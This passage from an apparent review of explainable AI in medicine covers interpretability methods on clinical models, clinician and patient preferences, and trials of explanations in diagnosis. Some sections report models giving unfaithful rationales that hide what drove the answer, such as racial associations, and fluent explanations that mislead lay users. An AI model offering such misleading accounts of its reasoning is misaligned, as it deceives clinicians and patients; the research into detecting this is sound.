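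The labels depend on which texts the naming model is given. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, found a feature with the public label "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" that was often active in hospital notes about replacing heart valves. The features themselves depend on the text used to train the autoencoder. When O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained autoencoders only on medical questions, they got features for glandular fever and fractures of the femur. A general-purpose autoencoder had features for the word "often" and for "a" and "an".

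Some features make no sense to people under any label. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) looked at sets of five snippets, four of which activated the same feature, and tried to pick the odd one out. They succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, but scored below 30% on about one feature in seven.

### Tracing the steps towards a diagnosis

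Circuit tracing replaces parts of the model with transcoders, which are close relatives of sparse autoencoders. A transcoder imitates one part of the network using readable features. Researchers can then calculate how much each active feature contributes to a later one. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) defines the contribution as the feature's activity multiplied by the strength of its connection, so an activity of 3 and a connection of 0.2 contribute 0.6. Together the contributions form an attribution graph for one prompt.

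In a medical example from Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, Lindsey and colleagues told Claude 3.5 Haiku about a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. When asked which one other symptom to check for, the model chose visual disturbances, a warning sign of preeclampsia. This is a dangerous complication of pregnancy that they had not named in the prompt.

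The graph ran from features for the woman's condition to features for preeclampsia, and from there to features for its other symptoms. Pregnancy contributed most to the preeclampsia features, followed by blood pressure. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders were also active. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's most likely answer became decreased appetite, a symptom of those disorders. This is much better evidence that preeclampsia influenced the answer than a rationale that mentions it, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and the answer changed.

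The case was a textbook one, however, and the graph showed only part of the computation. In a less clear-cut case, a man had fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model suggested asking about chest pain. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell from the graph whether the model was comparing one heart condition with another. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that such a graph can justify only "local" trust, for one type of diagnosis in one type of case.

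Reading the graphs also takes a lot of work. Tan, Xue and colleagues, in *Efficient Transcoder Adaptation for Fine-Tuned Models*, traced diagnoses in a small model and found direct links from symptoms to diseases alongside longer routes through intermediate concepts, some of them wrong. They had to label features by hand to separate correct from incorrect reasoning, and did so for just 10 cases.

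### Can medical experts read the labels?

A November 2026 study by Bouchacourt and Brison of Doctolib, a French health technology company, appears to be the only published test of internal features with clinicians. Five medical experts read descriptions of 30 features, each paired with a passage of medical text. Half of the passages activated the paired feature, and the experts rated whether each one would, from 1 ("definitely not") to 4 ("definitely yes").

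The experts' average ratings correlated at 0.81 with what the features did. A passage that activated its feature would receive a higher rating than one that didn't about 92% of the time (AUROC 0.92). Treated as yes-or-no predictions, the averages were right for 27 of the 30 passages, and all three mistakes were missed activations.

So medical experts can understand the labels, or at least the good ones. The researchers drew the 30 features at random from the 60 with the highest automated scores and reported only the five experts' combined ratings, which tend to be more accurate than one person's. When a language model made similar predictions for a broader set of features, the correlation was 0.44 at best and fell to between 0.23 and 0.33 on other medical collections. A single clinician given arbitrary features would probably do worse than 27 out of 30.

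The study doesn't show whether the labels improve decisions, because nobody in it used them to answer a clinical question or judge a search result.

A search error that Bouchacourt and Brison analysed suggests that looking inside the model would help engineers more than doctors. The query was about the laboratory monitoring that newborns on oral retinoids need. A passage about acne patients ranked fourth, and the passage with the answer ranked 23rd. Features for laboratory tests, retinoids and surveillance all favoured the acne passage, which repeats those words, while its score for "infant health" was zero. An engineer could use this to improve the search, but a doctor could tell that the acne passage wasn't about newborns just by reading it.

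### Race inside clinical models

Bias is harder for a doctor to see because it may not show in any single answer. Ahsan and Wallace used two small Gemma 2 models to study hospital discharge summaries, only 4.3% of which mentioned race, and looked for the feature that best predicted whether a patient was Black. This feature was active on "African American" and on conditions more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. It was also active on cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

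To test whether the feature could affect answers, Ahsan and Wallace strengthened it while the models judged whether patients were at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Strengthening a feature for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger. None of the models' rationales gave race as a reason, and one cited the patient's stress, anxiety and medication instead. The researchers chose a strength that would produce many "yes" answers without spoiling the text, so these increases do not estimate the bias on ordinary notes.

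Switching off the feature worked well only on a simple task. When the smaller model had to invent patients with cocaine abuse, it made 88% of them Black. An instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced this to 64%, and switching off the feature reduced it to 46%. On more realistic tasks, such as judging a patient's risk from a note, switching off all the race features the researchers found changed the models' preference for "yes" over "no" by less than 3%. An instruction not to make assumptions about race worked better, narrowing the gap between Black and white versions of the same case in four of five tasks.

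Ahsan and Wallace found that gap by changing the stated race and comparing the answers, which requires no access to the model's internals. The internal feature also provided a list of things the model associates with Black patients, some of which an auditor might not have thought to test.

Race may be hard to switch off because no single feature represents it. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (Hu, Li and Gao, 2026) examined three open models and found that sensitivity to race and ethnicity was spread over many units, which also responded to geography, language or surnames. An auditor who sees no activity in a "race" feature therefore can't conclude that race played no part. In the same study, reversing selected units changed some biased predictions but left much of the bias in place. Gender may be easier to isolate. According to *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models* (2026),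 earlier work found it concentrated in the middle layers of a model, where researchers could change it reliably.

### A useful feature may not be the cause

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, October 2026) reviewed 138 studies and found that different kinds of success are often confused. An autoencoder may recover patterns that are really in the model. A feature's description may predict when the feature is active, which is what the five medical experts tested. The feature may be part of how the model reaches its answers, or it may be useful for some task. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others.

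Researchers can't easily check whether a method has recovered a real model's features, because nobody has a list of the true ones. On artificial data with 128 known patterns, one common design recovered 98.4% of them when it kept 20 features active, but only 23.4% when it kept 50.

Changing a feature and seeing the answer change doesn't prove that the model normally uses that feature either. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which the change worked through a route that the unaltered model didn't use. The same could be true of the belligerence experiment, which shows that the feature can push a model towards "yes", but not that it does so when the model reads an ordinary note.

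Simpler methods are sometimes more useful than sparse autoencoders. In one test of controlling which language a model writes in, adjusting the model's internal activity directly scored 84.5, against 42.3 for the best sparse autoencoder set-up, although the two adjusted different layers. Lamsiyah and colleagues advise anyone who already knows what they want to predict to start with an ordinary classifier trained on the model's activity. They see a stronger case for sparse autoencoders when a reusable list of features helps people discover things they weren't looking for, which is more typical of an auditor's work than of a doctor's appointment.

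### Developers and auditors, or doctors and caseworkers?

These methods need access to the model's internal activity, which developers have and can give to auditors. A hospital or benefits office that pays for a commercial chatbot usually sees only the text. Developers can also change the model when they find a fault, and they have the time to study one feature for days.

The tools also need specialists. The three test users of *DECODE* (2026), a system for finding faulty feature labels, were all interpretability researchers with at least a year's experience, and even they received a 30-minute tutorial. *Bridging trust and performance in intelligent systems* describes internal methods as computationally intensive and hard to transfer between models or communicate to clinicians.

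Inexperienced users might also be too easily impressed. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), beginners rated explanations of one neural network 0.65 points higher than experts did. The network wasn't a language model, but a caseworker looking at an attribution graph could well make the same mistake.

A doctor or caseworker might not have to see the model's internal features, because software could monitor them and show a warning when an answer looks unreliable. Metzger, Patil and colleagues (2026) argue in *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* that sparse autoencoders can help detect failures and may be essential for using language models safely in medicine. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a detector can identify errors without explaining their cause, so a warning could be useful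 even if nobody fully understood the features behind it.

Researchers are working on signals that might trigger such warnings. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) searches attribution graphs for patterns that predict faulty reasoning steps, and *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* uses traced circuits to detect unfaithful rationales. *PSF-Med* (2026) uses internal features to study why a model that reads medical images changes its answer when someone rephrases the question.

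Warnings would be most valuable when the reader has no other way to notice the problem, as with the applicant's address. They would also have to be right often enough for people to keep reading them. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a detector flags 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. The detector would produce 40 justified warnings and 95 false alarms. About 70% of the warnings would be mistaken, and staff might start to ignore them.

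None of these studies measured whether a feature, a graph or a warning improved a clinician's decision, and none involved teachers or officials at work. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Large Language Models in Medicine* explores whether knowing how models work could help clinicians interpret the models' output, but leaves testing with users to future studies. O'Neill and colleagues also call for experiments on the practical benefits of their medical features.

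For now, these methods are better suited to developers and auditors, who have the access and time to use them and whose job is to find faults that no single case reveals. Warnings based on the model's internal features could plausibly help caseworkers, but this is untested. A fair trial would give caseworkers the same files with no warning, with a warning based on internal features, or with a warning based on rerunning the model after removing details such as the address. If the warnings from rerunning the model helped just as much, an office would have little reason to pay for those based on internal features.

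## What do clinicians and patients ask of an explanation?

Doctors and nurses mostly want to know what to do with a model's output, more than how the model works. In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels and Penders (2026) re-analysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted guidance that fitted their role and their patients, while the experts put more weight on technical characteristics and performance figures.

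Much of the research on what clinicians want from explanations concerns older predictive models. These models take a fixed set of measurements, such as pulse and blood pressure, and return a risk score without reasons, so researchers add a feature attribution or a rule to explain the score. A language model writes its own fluent rationale, so findings about the older models may not hold for it.

### Alerts, diagnoses, treatments and summaries

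For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about a predictive model that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate. Twelve of the 14 said they would use an explanation as a prompt to review the patient, alongside everything else they knew. Ten wanted facts they could act on, such as a trend in the patient's breathing rate. A senior nurse saw little value in an explanation that cited length of stay, because staff already know that long stays are risky. Nine participants asked for the patient's history and other illnesses, and seven wanted explanations to be short and optional.

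Diagnosis calls for more explanation than routine decisions do. Six of the 14 participants said that the need grows with the complexity of the case. One nurse contrasted allocating a bed with diagnosing a suspected pneumonia that might be chronic lung disease. Two participants said that junior staff need explanations more than senior staff do. Rahman and colleagues suggest that juniors learn from explanations, while seniors look at them mainly when the output surprises them. Three participants warned against ambiguous factors, and one of them, a senior doctor, said that a fact shown out of context can leave a doctor less certain.

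With language models, physicians can also judge the diagnostic reasoning itself. In *Do I Trust the AI?*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 37 physicians rate clinical case analyses written by language models and by other doctors. The physicians thought more highly of models that scored better on standard medical tests, but each further gain in score raised their opinion less. The researchers argue that doctors care less about absolute correctness than about whether the reasoning suits real clinical work and limits the risk to the patient.

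Clinicians are more guarded about treatment. One of the Australian doctors would trust a system to list the patients to see first, but not to choose drugs or doses. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) watched 12 US clinicians use language models on two hard cases. In one, a lung transplant patient with pneumonia, poor kidney function and a severe penicillin allergy needed an antibiotic. The clinicians mostly used the models to look up doses and side effects, and made the decision themselves. When the model ranked several options, they wanted to know which one to pick.

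There is less evidence about summaries of records. One physician in the same study complained that an AI scribe, which writes up a consultation from a recording, confused the two speakers. The physician would mention a swollen hand, and the notes would report it as the patient's own complaint. With an error like this, the physician would need to see which moment in the conversation the sentence came from, and a rationale would not help.

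### When two explanations disagree

Two feature attribution methods can pick out different factors for the same prediction about a patient. Researchers call this the disagreement problem. The methods may measure different things, so a disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that either one is faulty. In the earlier example of a teacher's two questions, each question had a Shapley value of 0.5 but a deletion effect of 0.

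Rahman and colleagues showed their participants two such cases. For the first patient, one method ranked the vital sign that had triggered the alarm first, and the other left it out of its top three. For the second patient, both methods listed the right vital sign but ranked it differently. These disagreements largely didn't bother the clinicians as long as the alert was accurate. A senior doctor said that different pieces of evidence often lead to the same conclusion, and a nurse said that staff would have to work out what was wrong with the patient anyway.

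However, every alert in the exercise was correct, so the clinicians saw explanations disagree only where the disagreement was harmless. If an alert is wrong, conflicting explanations might be a useful warning, or the clinician might choose the explanation that looks right. One doctor preferred the second method because it "fits with my ground truth".

*Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023), an older study, similarly reports that doctors trusted explanations of a medical model when these matched their own view of the case, while students without medical expertise tended to judge the explanations by how faithful they were. A doctor who judges explanations by whether they match their own view would approve of the ibuprofen rationale about weak kidneys, even though the answer was based on the patient's age.

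### Which kinds of explanation do clinicians prefer?

*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of explanation for a model that estimates a patient's risk of death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. Thirty-nine hospital nurses and physicians assessed five realistic but synthetic patients.

For one patient, the feature attribution showed that the amount of oxygen they were receiving had raised the predicted risk most. The counterfactual showed that the patient would have left the highest-risk group with a lower heart rate, slower breathing, higher blood pressure and less oxygen being supplied. The rule listed conditions that were enough to keep the patient in that group, such as a heart rate above 92 and more than 20 breaths a minute.

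Participants rated how much they agreed with statements about each explanation, on a scale from −2 to +2. They also ranked the five measurements that mattered most for each patient, and could change the ranking after each explanation.

| | Feature attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It increased my trust in the prediction" | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| "It increased my understanding of the model" | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
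| "I understood the explanation" | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Average number of changes to the ranking | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

(The statements are paraphrased.)

Feature attribution ranked first on every measure, but by small margins, and its lead in trust was no longer statistically significant when participants rated each type overall at the end. Eighteen of the 39 participants wanted to see several types together. Most wanted short explanations, with 77% preferring a feature attribution that showed only the top few factors and 84% preferring a short rule. Physicians considered explanations more important after using them, but nurses did not. Brown and colleagues suspect this is because nurses more often follow set protocols, which an explanation is unlikely to change.

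Preferences also vary with specialty. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) asked ten Italian doctors about predictive models that advised whether to admit COVID-19 patients to hospital. The doctors saw Shapley values, a decision tree and a network of probabilities. Infectious disease specialists chose the Shapley values as most suitable in 72% of cases. Emergency doctors chose them in 44% of cases and the tree in 36%. One emergency doctor said the tree resembled the flowcharts that emergency doctors already have in mind.

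The popular explanations did not make these doctors suspicious of bad advice. Each doctor saw five correct and five incorrect predictions, and together they agreed with the prediction in 86 of 100 judgements. Even if they accepted all 50 correct predictions, they must also have accepted at least 36 of the 50 incorrect ones. The explanations may not have caused this, because the study had no comparison group without explanations and the incorrect cases seem to have been harder.

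Clinicians also seem to prefer medical reasons to numbers alone. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), 63 surgeons and physicians decided on blood products for patients before surgery, then saw a system's advice and decided again. They accepted the advice more readily with a clinical explanation than with the result alone or the result plus Shapley values. Heart specialists interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* liked charts of Shapley values when these matched their experience, but some needed to be told what a Shapley value was. The specialists also asked for normal ranges and trends over time.

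All these preference studies used predictive models. The surgeons' result is probably the most relevant to language models, which can produce a clinical explanation for almost any recommendation, right or wrong.

### Is it reasonable to trust an explanation more than an accuracy figure?

In *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI*, Ríos-Díaz (2026) asked 275 Spanish health professionals to rate 16 imaginary clinical AI systems whose descriptions varied in eight respects. A familiar interface had the largest effect on trust (0.71), followed by agreement within the team (0.64) and explainability (0.63). Stated accuracy had an effect of only 0.10.

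The size of each effect depends on how much the descriptions differed, so these numbers don't mean that explainability is six times as important as accuracy in general. Professionals would presumably react more to a fall in accuracy from 95% to 60% than to one from 95% to 90%.

It is reasonable to discount a model's stated accuracy, because the figure may come from a different hospital with different patients and doesn't show whether the model is right about the current one. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) describes an experiment with 272 participants in which showing how a system had performed on similar past cases improved decisions, but stating its overall accuracy did not. One of the Australian doctors likewise said that evidence from the same type of hospital, with similar electronic systems, would earn trust more quickly.

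Clinicians risk replacing the accuracy figure with something less informative. A familiar screen is no evidence that the advice is right. Colleagues' agreement is better evidence if they have checked the system's results, but not if they all trust the same screen. An explanation helps if the clinician compares it with the patient's record, but its presence alone shows very little.

Mistaken trust may also be hard to undo. Vinas, Blanco and Matute's *Doctors vs. Algorithms* found that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI system's suggestions.

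Clinicians don't always put explanations first when asked directly. In *Towards HCXAI*, Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez interviewed six health professionals and surveyed 41, who ranked clinical validation and bias above explainability as reasons for trust but still wanted explanations. These answers are compatible with the Spanish ratings, because people may believe that validation matters most and yet respond more strongly to an explanation when they judge a particular system.

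In the more encouraging cases, clinicians use the explanation to check the system. Kidney and obstetric specialists in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) could click on a point in time to see the patient's key measurements. The researchers concluded that trust came from this checking, and that it let clinicians separate their confidence from the model's accuracy. That separation is welcome if the clinician has verified the evidence for the patient concerned, but it would be worrying if the display only made the clinician more confident.

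### Chat, display or voice

Clinicians often don't read language models' explanations in full. In the study by Rahdari and colleagues, clinicians gave the model plenty of detail about the case in 82% of encounters but skimmed its response in 70%. One clinician had already decided on an antibiotic plan and asked only about the dose of vancomycin for a patient with poor kidney function. The model replied with several paragraphs of reasons and alternatives, and the clinician stopped reading as soon as the dose appeared.

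Requiring clinicians to write a note to a specialist about the case, and then use it as their prompt, seemed to help. The five of 12 clinicians who did this checked more carefully whether the response addressed the main problem and suited the patient's other conditions. This is only a promising sign, because the group was small and clinicians weren't randomly assigned.

The researchers also discussed 14 possible displays with the clinicians, who preferred scores, side-by-side cards and graphs that showed why some options had been ruled out. Displays that required zooming or opening layers were less popular because they hid information the clinicians wanted to compare. The clinicians also disliked percentages, and one didn't know what to do with "a 63% confidence". But six of the 14 Australian participants wanted to know how certain a prediction was or whether it might be biased.

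One clinician liked the graph because it made the reasoning traceable, so they didn't have to guess how the model "got there". But a graph generated by a language model is still a rationale, and it may be just as unfaithful as a written one. Its advantage is that a busy doctor is more likely to look at it and notice a mistake.

Some clinicians had used AI scribes and could imagine asking questions aloud, though nobody tested voice in this study. Spoken answers seemed unsuitable for decisions, since a listener can't skim them or easily compare them with laboratory results. Some patients were also uncomfortable about being recorded.

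### What patients need that doctors don't

A 74-year-old with knee pain and her doctor need different information. The doctor wants to check that ibuprofen is dangerous for someone who has weak kidneys and takes ramipril. The patient may want to know what she can take instead, which symptoms should worry her, and whether her doctor agrees with the advice.

Patients also need explanations in words they understand. In *Validation of an AI-powered mobile application for personalizing medical note explanations*, 54 participants compared medical notes with AI-written explanations of them and preferred the explanations in 70% of their ratings. In *Artificial intelligence-generated pre-visit summaries improved communication outcomes in neurosurgical consultations* (Xi, 2026), patients who received plain-language AI summaries before a consultation reported better interactions. *Exploring the Effect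 of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024) tested explanations of a cancer-risk calculator on members of the public and medical students. A simple method did better than a chart of Shapley values when it was explained in text but not when it was shown as a chart, so the text seems to have made the difference.

Clear wording can't protect patients from wrong advice, and patients have less medical knowledge than physicians to check that advice against. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which fluent explanations of wrong advice reduced lay users' accuracy by about 21%, while physicians' accuracy held steady.

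Patients may therefore look for assurance from someone who can check. *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* asked 3,000 US adults to choose between imaginary medical visits involving AI. EndoAI (2026) reports that they preferred visits with better AI performance, a clinician present, representative training data and outside oversight. According to *patient trust in medical ai*, a summary of the results, approval by a national regulator made people 11.1% more likely to choose a visit, compared with 7.8% for certification by a local hospital. The survey did not vary explanations, so it can't show how much patients would value them relative to these other features.

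Patients might also want to know whether AI was involved. *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose* (2026) argues that patients should be told when AI plays a meaningful part in a diagnosis or treatment decision, even if nobody can explain the technical details.

Counterfactuals seem to appeal more to patients than to doctors. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news report on a study of clinical scenarios, says that physicians and people standing in for patients both valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactuals. This is probably because counterfactuals suggest something to change, such as weight or smoking.

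Counterfactuals are risky for patients because what would change the model's prediction may differ from what would make the patient better. In the example from Brown and colleagues, the predicted risk fell if the patient was receiving less oxygen, because patients who need less oxygen tend to be healthier. A doctor would know not to turn the oxygen down, but a patient or relative who read the same explanation might need to be told.

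## Do explanations improve the decisions of clinicians and patients?

Clinicians usually decide better with a good model's advice than without it, but experiments have had mixed results on whether adding an explanation improves their decisions further. In one trial, radiologists did best when the advice came with step-by-step rationales, though that advice was also more accurate than the advice in the other conditions. In another experiment, lay people followed advice more readily when it came with a written explanation than with any other kind, even when the advice was wrong.

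### Radiologists and chains of thought

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from an image quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI scans, and the radiologists typed a diagnosis instead of choosing from options.

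The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group had no help. The other three saw output from GPT-4, including its mistakes, each in a different format: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a chain of thought that ended in one diagnosis.

| | Diagnosis only | Ranked list | Chain of thought |
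|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' gain over no help (percentage points) | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-4's diagnosis was right (for the list, its first choice) | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was right | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Radiologists gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

(Where there is a range, the figure depended on whether the explanation was correct.)

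Only the chain of thought produced a statistically significant gain over no help. The gain was 7.2 points larger than with the diagnosis alone and 9.7 points larger than with the list. The radiologists rated all three kinds of output about equally helpful, so a satisfaction survey would not have shown the difference.

The ranked list led people to repeat GPT-4's mistakes most often. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete and discourages people from considering others. That can't fully explain the effect, because in three of the seven cases where GPT-4's first choice was wrong, the right diagnosis was second on the list.

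A single recommendation also did well in a study of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 US critical care physicians to choose fluids and blood-pressure drugs for complex cases. The advice came from a predictive model, not a language model, and was poor enough that always following its single recommendation would have led to the best treatment only 32% of the time. Physicians who saw that recommendation chose the best treatment 56% of the time, compared with 48% for those who saw two or three options to consider, 47% for those without advice, and 43% for those who saw options to avoid. Only the difference between the single recommendation and the options to avoid was statistically significant.

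Physicians who received a single poor recommendation often seem to have used it as a starting point and chosen a similar treatment, such as a slightly different amount of fluid. Those given several options tended to pick one of them, whether or not the options were good.

### Was it the explanation or the advice?

The radiologists who saw a chain of thought also received more accurate advice. GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right when it reasoned step by step, compared with 15 when it gave only a diagnosis and 13 when it gave a list.

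Each of the 20 cases accounts for 5 percentage points. The radiologists followed correct advice about nine times in ten, so correct advice on one more case could raise their average by up to 4.5 points, more than half of the 7.2-point lead over the diagnosis alone. Correct advice on three more cases could raise it by up to 13.5 points, more than the entire lead over the list. The actual effects are probably smaller, because the radiologists would have got some of these cases right anyway.

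Spitzer and colleagues checked for this problem in two ways. The chain of thought still had an advantage in a statistical analysis that controlled for whether each diagnosis and explanation was right. But it had no significant advantage when they kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong. They note that the second check excludes the cases where help made the most difference. It also leaves fewer cases, so it could easily miss a modest benefit.

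The researchers believe that the chain of thought helped radiologists judge whether the advice was right, but their figures support this only in comparison with the ranked list. When the suggested diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave it about as often with a chain of thought as when it came alone. When it was right, they gave it 94% of the time if the reasoning was faulty and 91% if the reasoning was correct. Radiologists who were checking the reasoning should have accepted the diagnosis less often when the reasoning was faulty. However, these percentages come from few cases, and the cases were different for each format.

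A cleaner test gives everyone the same advice and adds the reasoning afterwards. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 28 physicians at a Chinese hospital each diagnosed five patients with rare blood diseases. They answered first on their own, again after seeing ten possible diagnoses from OpenAI's o1 model, and a third time after seeing o1's reasoning.

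The list of diagnoses improved the physicians' scores, mainly among recently trained doctors and those from other specialties. Adding the reasoning didn't improve scores significantly, and it didn't help physicians when the correct diagnosis was missing from the list. This evidence isn't decisive either, because the study was small and physicians who had just answered twice may have been reluctant to change their minds again.

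Asking a model for step-by-step reasoning seems worthwhile if it makes the diagnosis more accurate. It is still unclear whether a hospital should show the steps to its doctors.

### Lay people, doctors and skin disease

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared the same four kinds of explanation in lay people and doctors. The study, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026, is the source of the 21% figure that Columbia DBMI reported.

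In one study, 623 lay people decided whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each judged 12 photographs with and without help from an AI system that was wrong about two of them. Some participants saw only the system's prediction and its confidence. Others saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the prediction, similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images.

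| Change in lay people's accuracy (percentage points) | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations had the largest effect in both directions. Their overall effect depends on p, the share of cases in which the AI is right:

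change in accuracy = 13.4 × p − 21.1 × (1 − p)

When the AI is right in 10 of 12 cases, the overall gain is 7.7 points. The gain falls to zero if the AI is right only 61% of the time. Compared with the prediction alone, a written explanation adds 4.8 points when the AI is right and subtracts 6.5 when it is wrong, so it helps on average if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. Both thresholds assume that the AI's overall accuracy doesn't change how people respond to each answer.

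The averages also give equal weight to both kinds of mistake, although missing a melanoma is far worse than mistaking a harmless mole for one. The AI raised accuracy on harmless moles by 11 points across all four kinds of explanation. Half the photographs showed melanomas and the overall gain was 6 points, so accuracy on melanomas could have risen by only about 1 point.

GPT-4V rarely described signs of disease that weren't there, but it could make ambiguous signs sound decisive. When the AI misclassified an unusual but harmless mole as melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that "The shape of one half does not match the other half." When the AI was right and dermatologists had rated the written explanations as poor, lay people trusted those explanations more than heat maps or similar photographs. This trust did no harm in those cases, but it suggests that lay people weren't judging the quality of the text.

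The 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses from a photograph alone, across 34 skin conditions. Wrong advice barely changed their accuracy. Written explanations helped them least, raising the share of correct first diagnoses by 17.7 percentage points, compared with 25.8 for the prediction alone. That difference was not statistically significant, so it does not show that the text held them back.

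The physicians' resistance to wrong advice is not very impressive, because their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so bad advice could not lower their accuracy much. They also often failed to use good advice. The AI was right in about 79% of cases, but the physicians' first diagnosis was right in only about 33% after they saw its prediction. The right diagnosis was among their three answers about 60% of the time, so many apparently listed the AI's suggestion without putting it first.

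Better evidence that expertise protects people comes from 320 medical students who did the same task as the physicians. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. But Xu and colleagues called participants deferential if they were right only when the AI was right. That includes a student who rejects a wrong suggestion and then makes a different mistake, so the measure partly reflects how much people know, not only how much they defer.

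Written explanations helped the physicians judge how sure to be. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI. This could be valuable because a doctor who knows when they are unsure can refer the patient to a dermatologist.

A separate image classifier made the predictions, and GPT-4V then wrote reasons for them. A chatbot might express doubt or revise its answer while explaining its own diagnosis, and the researchers acknowledge that their prompt may have encouraged a confident tone. The loss may therefore be smaller than 21 points with a more cautious system, but a patient who reads a fluent explanation can't tell which kind of system wrote it.

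### Chest X-rays

In an earlier experiment, written explanations misled people with medical training. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, showed 80 chest X-rays to each of 85 doctors and medical students who could read X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. An AI system suggested one finding for each image, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. Each participant saw 20 images with the suggestion alone, 20 with a heat map added, 20 with a written explanation added and 20 with both.

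Across all the images, the kind of explanation made no significant difference to accuracy. But when the suggestion was wrong, participants were 7.3 points less accurate with text alone than with text and a heat map, and 6.2 points less accurate than with a heat map alone. Text was most misleading when it contained a lot of correct information but supported the wrong finding. Similarly, physicians tested by Chanda and colleagues often gave up a right answer when a citation seemed to support a wrong one.

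The participants still ranked text explanations first on average and heat maps last. They thought the system with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although both were equally accurate. They spent 43 seconds on an image with a text explanation, compared with 36 seconds on one with no explanation.

Adding a heat map probably helped because readers could compare the words with a place on the image. The combination worked best when good explanations accompanied right suggestions and poor ones accompanied wrong suggestions, with accuracy 6.3 points higher than with no explanation. No hospital can arrange this, because it would need to know which suggestions were wrong. But a system whose explanations get visibly worse when it is wrong may be safer than one whose explanations always read well.

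Heat maps alone do not reliably protect clinicians from biased advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

### Some people do worse with explanations

An average can hide opposite effects on different people. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar in the UK to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images, which they don't normally do by eye. The study's AI system was not a language model, and it explained its estimates by showing which parts of an image resembled images it was trained on.

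The clinicians' average error was 23.5 days without help and 15.7 days with the model's estimate. Adding explanations reduced it to 14.3 days, a change small enough to be due to chance. Some clinicians improved with explanations while others got worse. One clinician's rate of agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, and another's fell from 97% to 69%.

Age, experience and previous opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit from explanations, although a study of ten people could easily miss such a pattern. The clinicians who said afterwards that the explanations had helped tended to be the ones who had improved, so letting staff turn explanations on or off might work better than choosing for them. The chest X-ray results are a reason for caution, because the most popular explanations there were not the most useful.

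### Does it matter who answers first?

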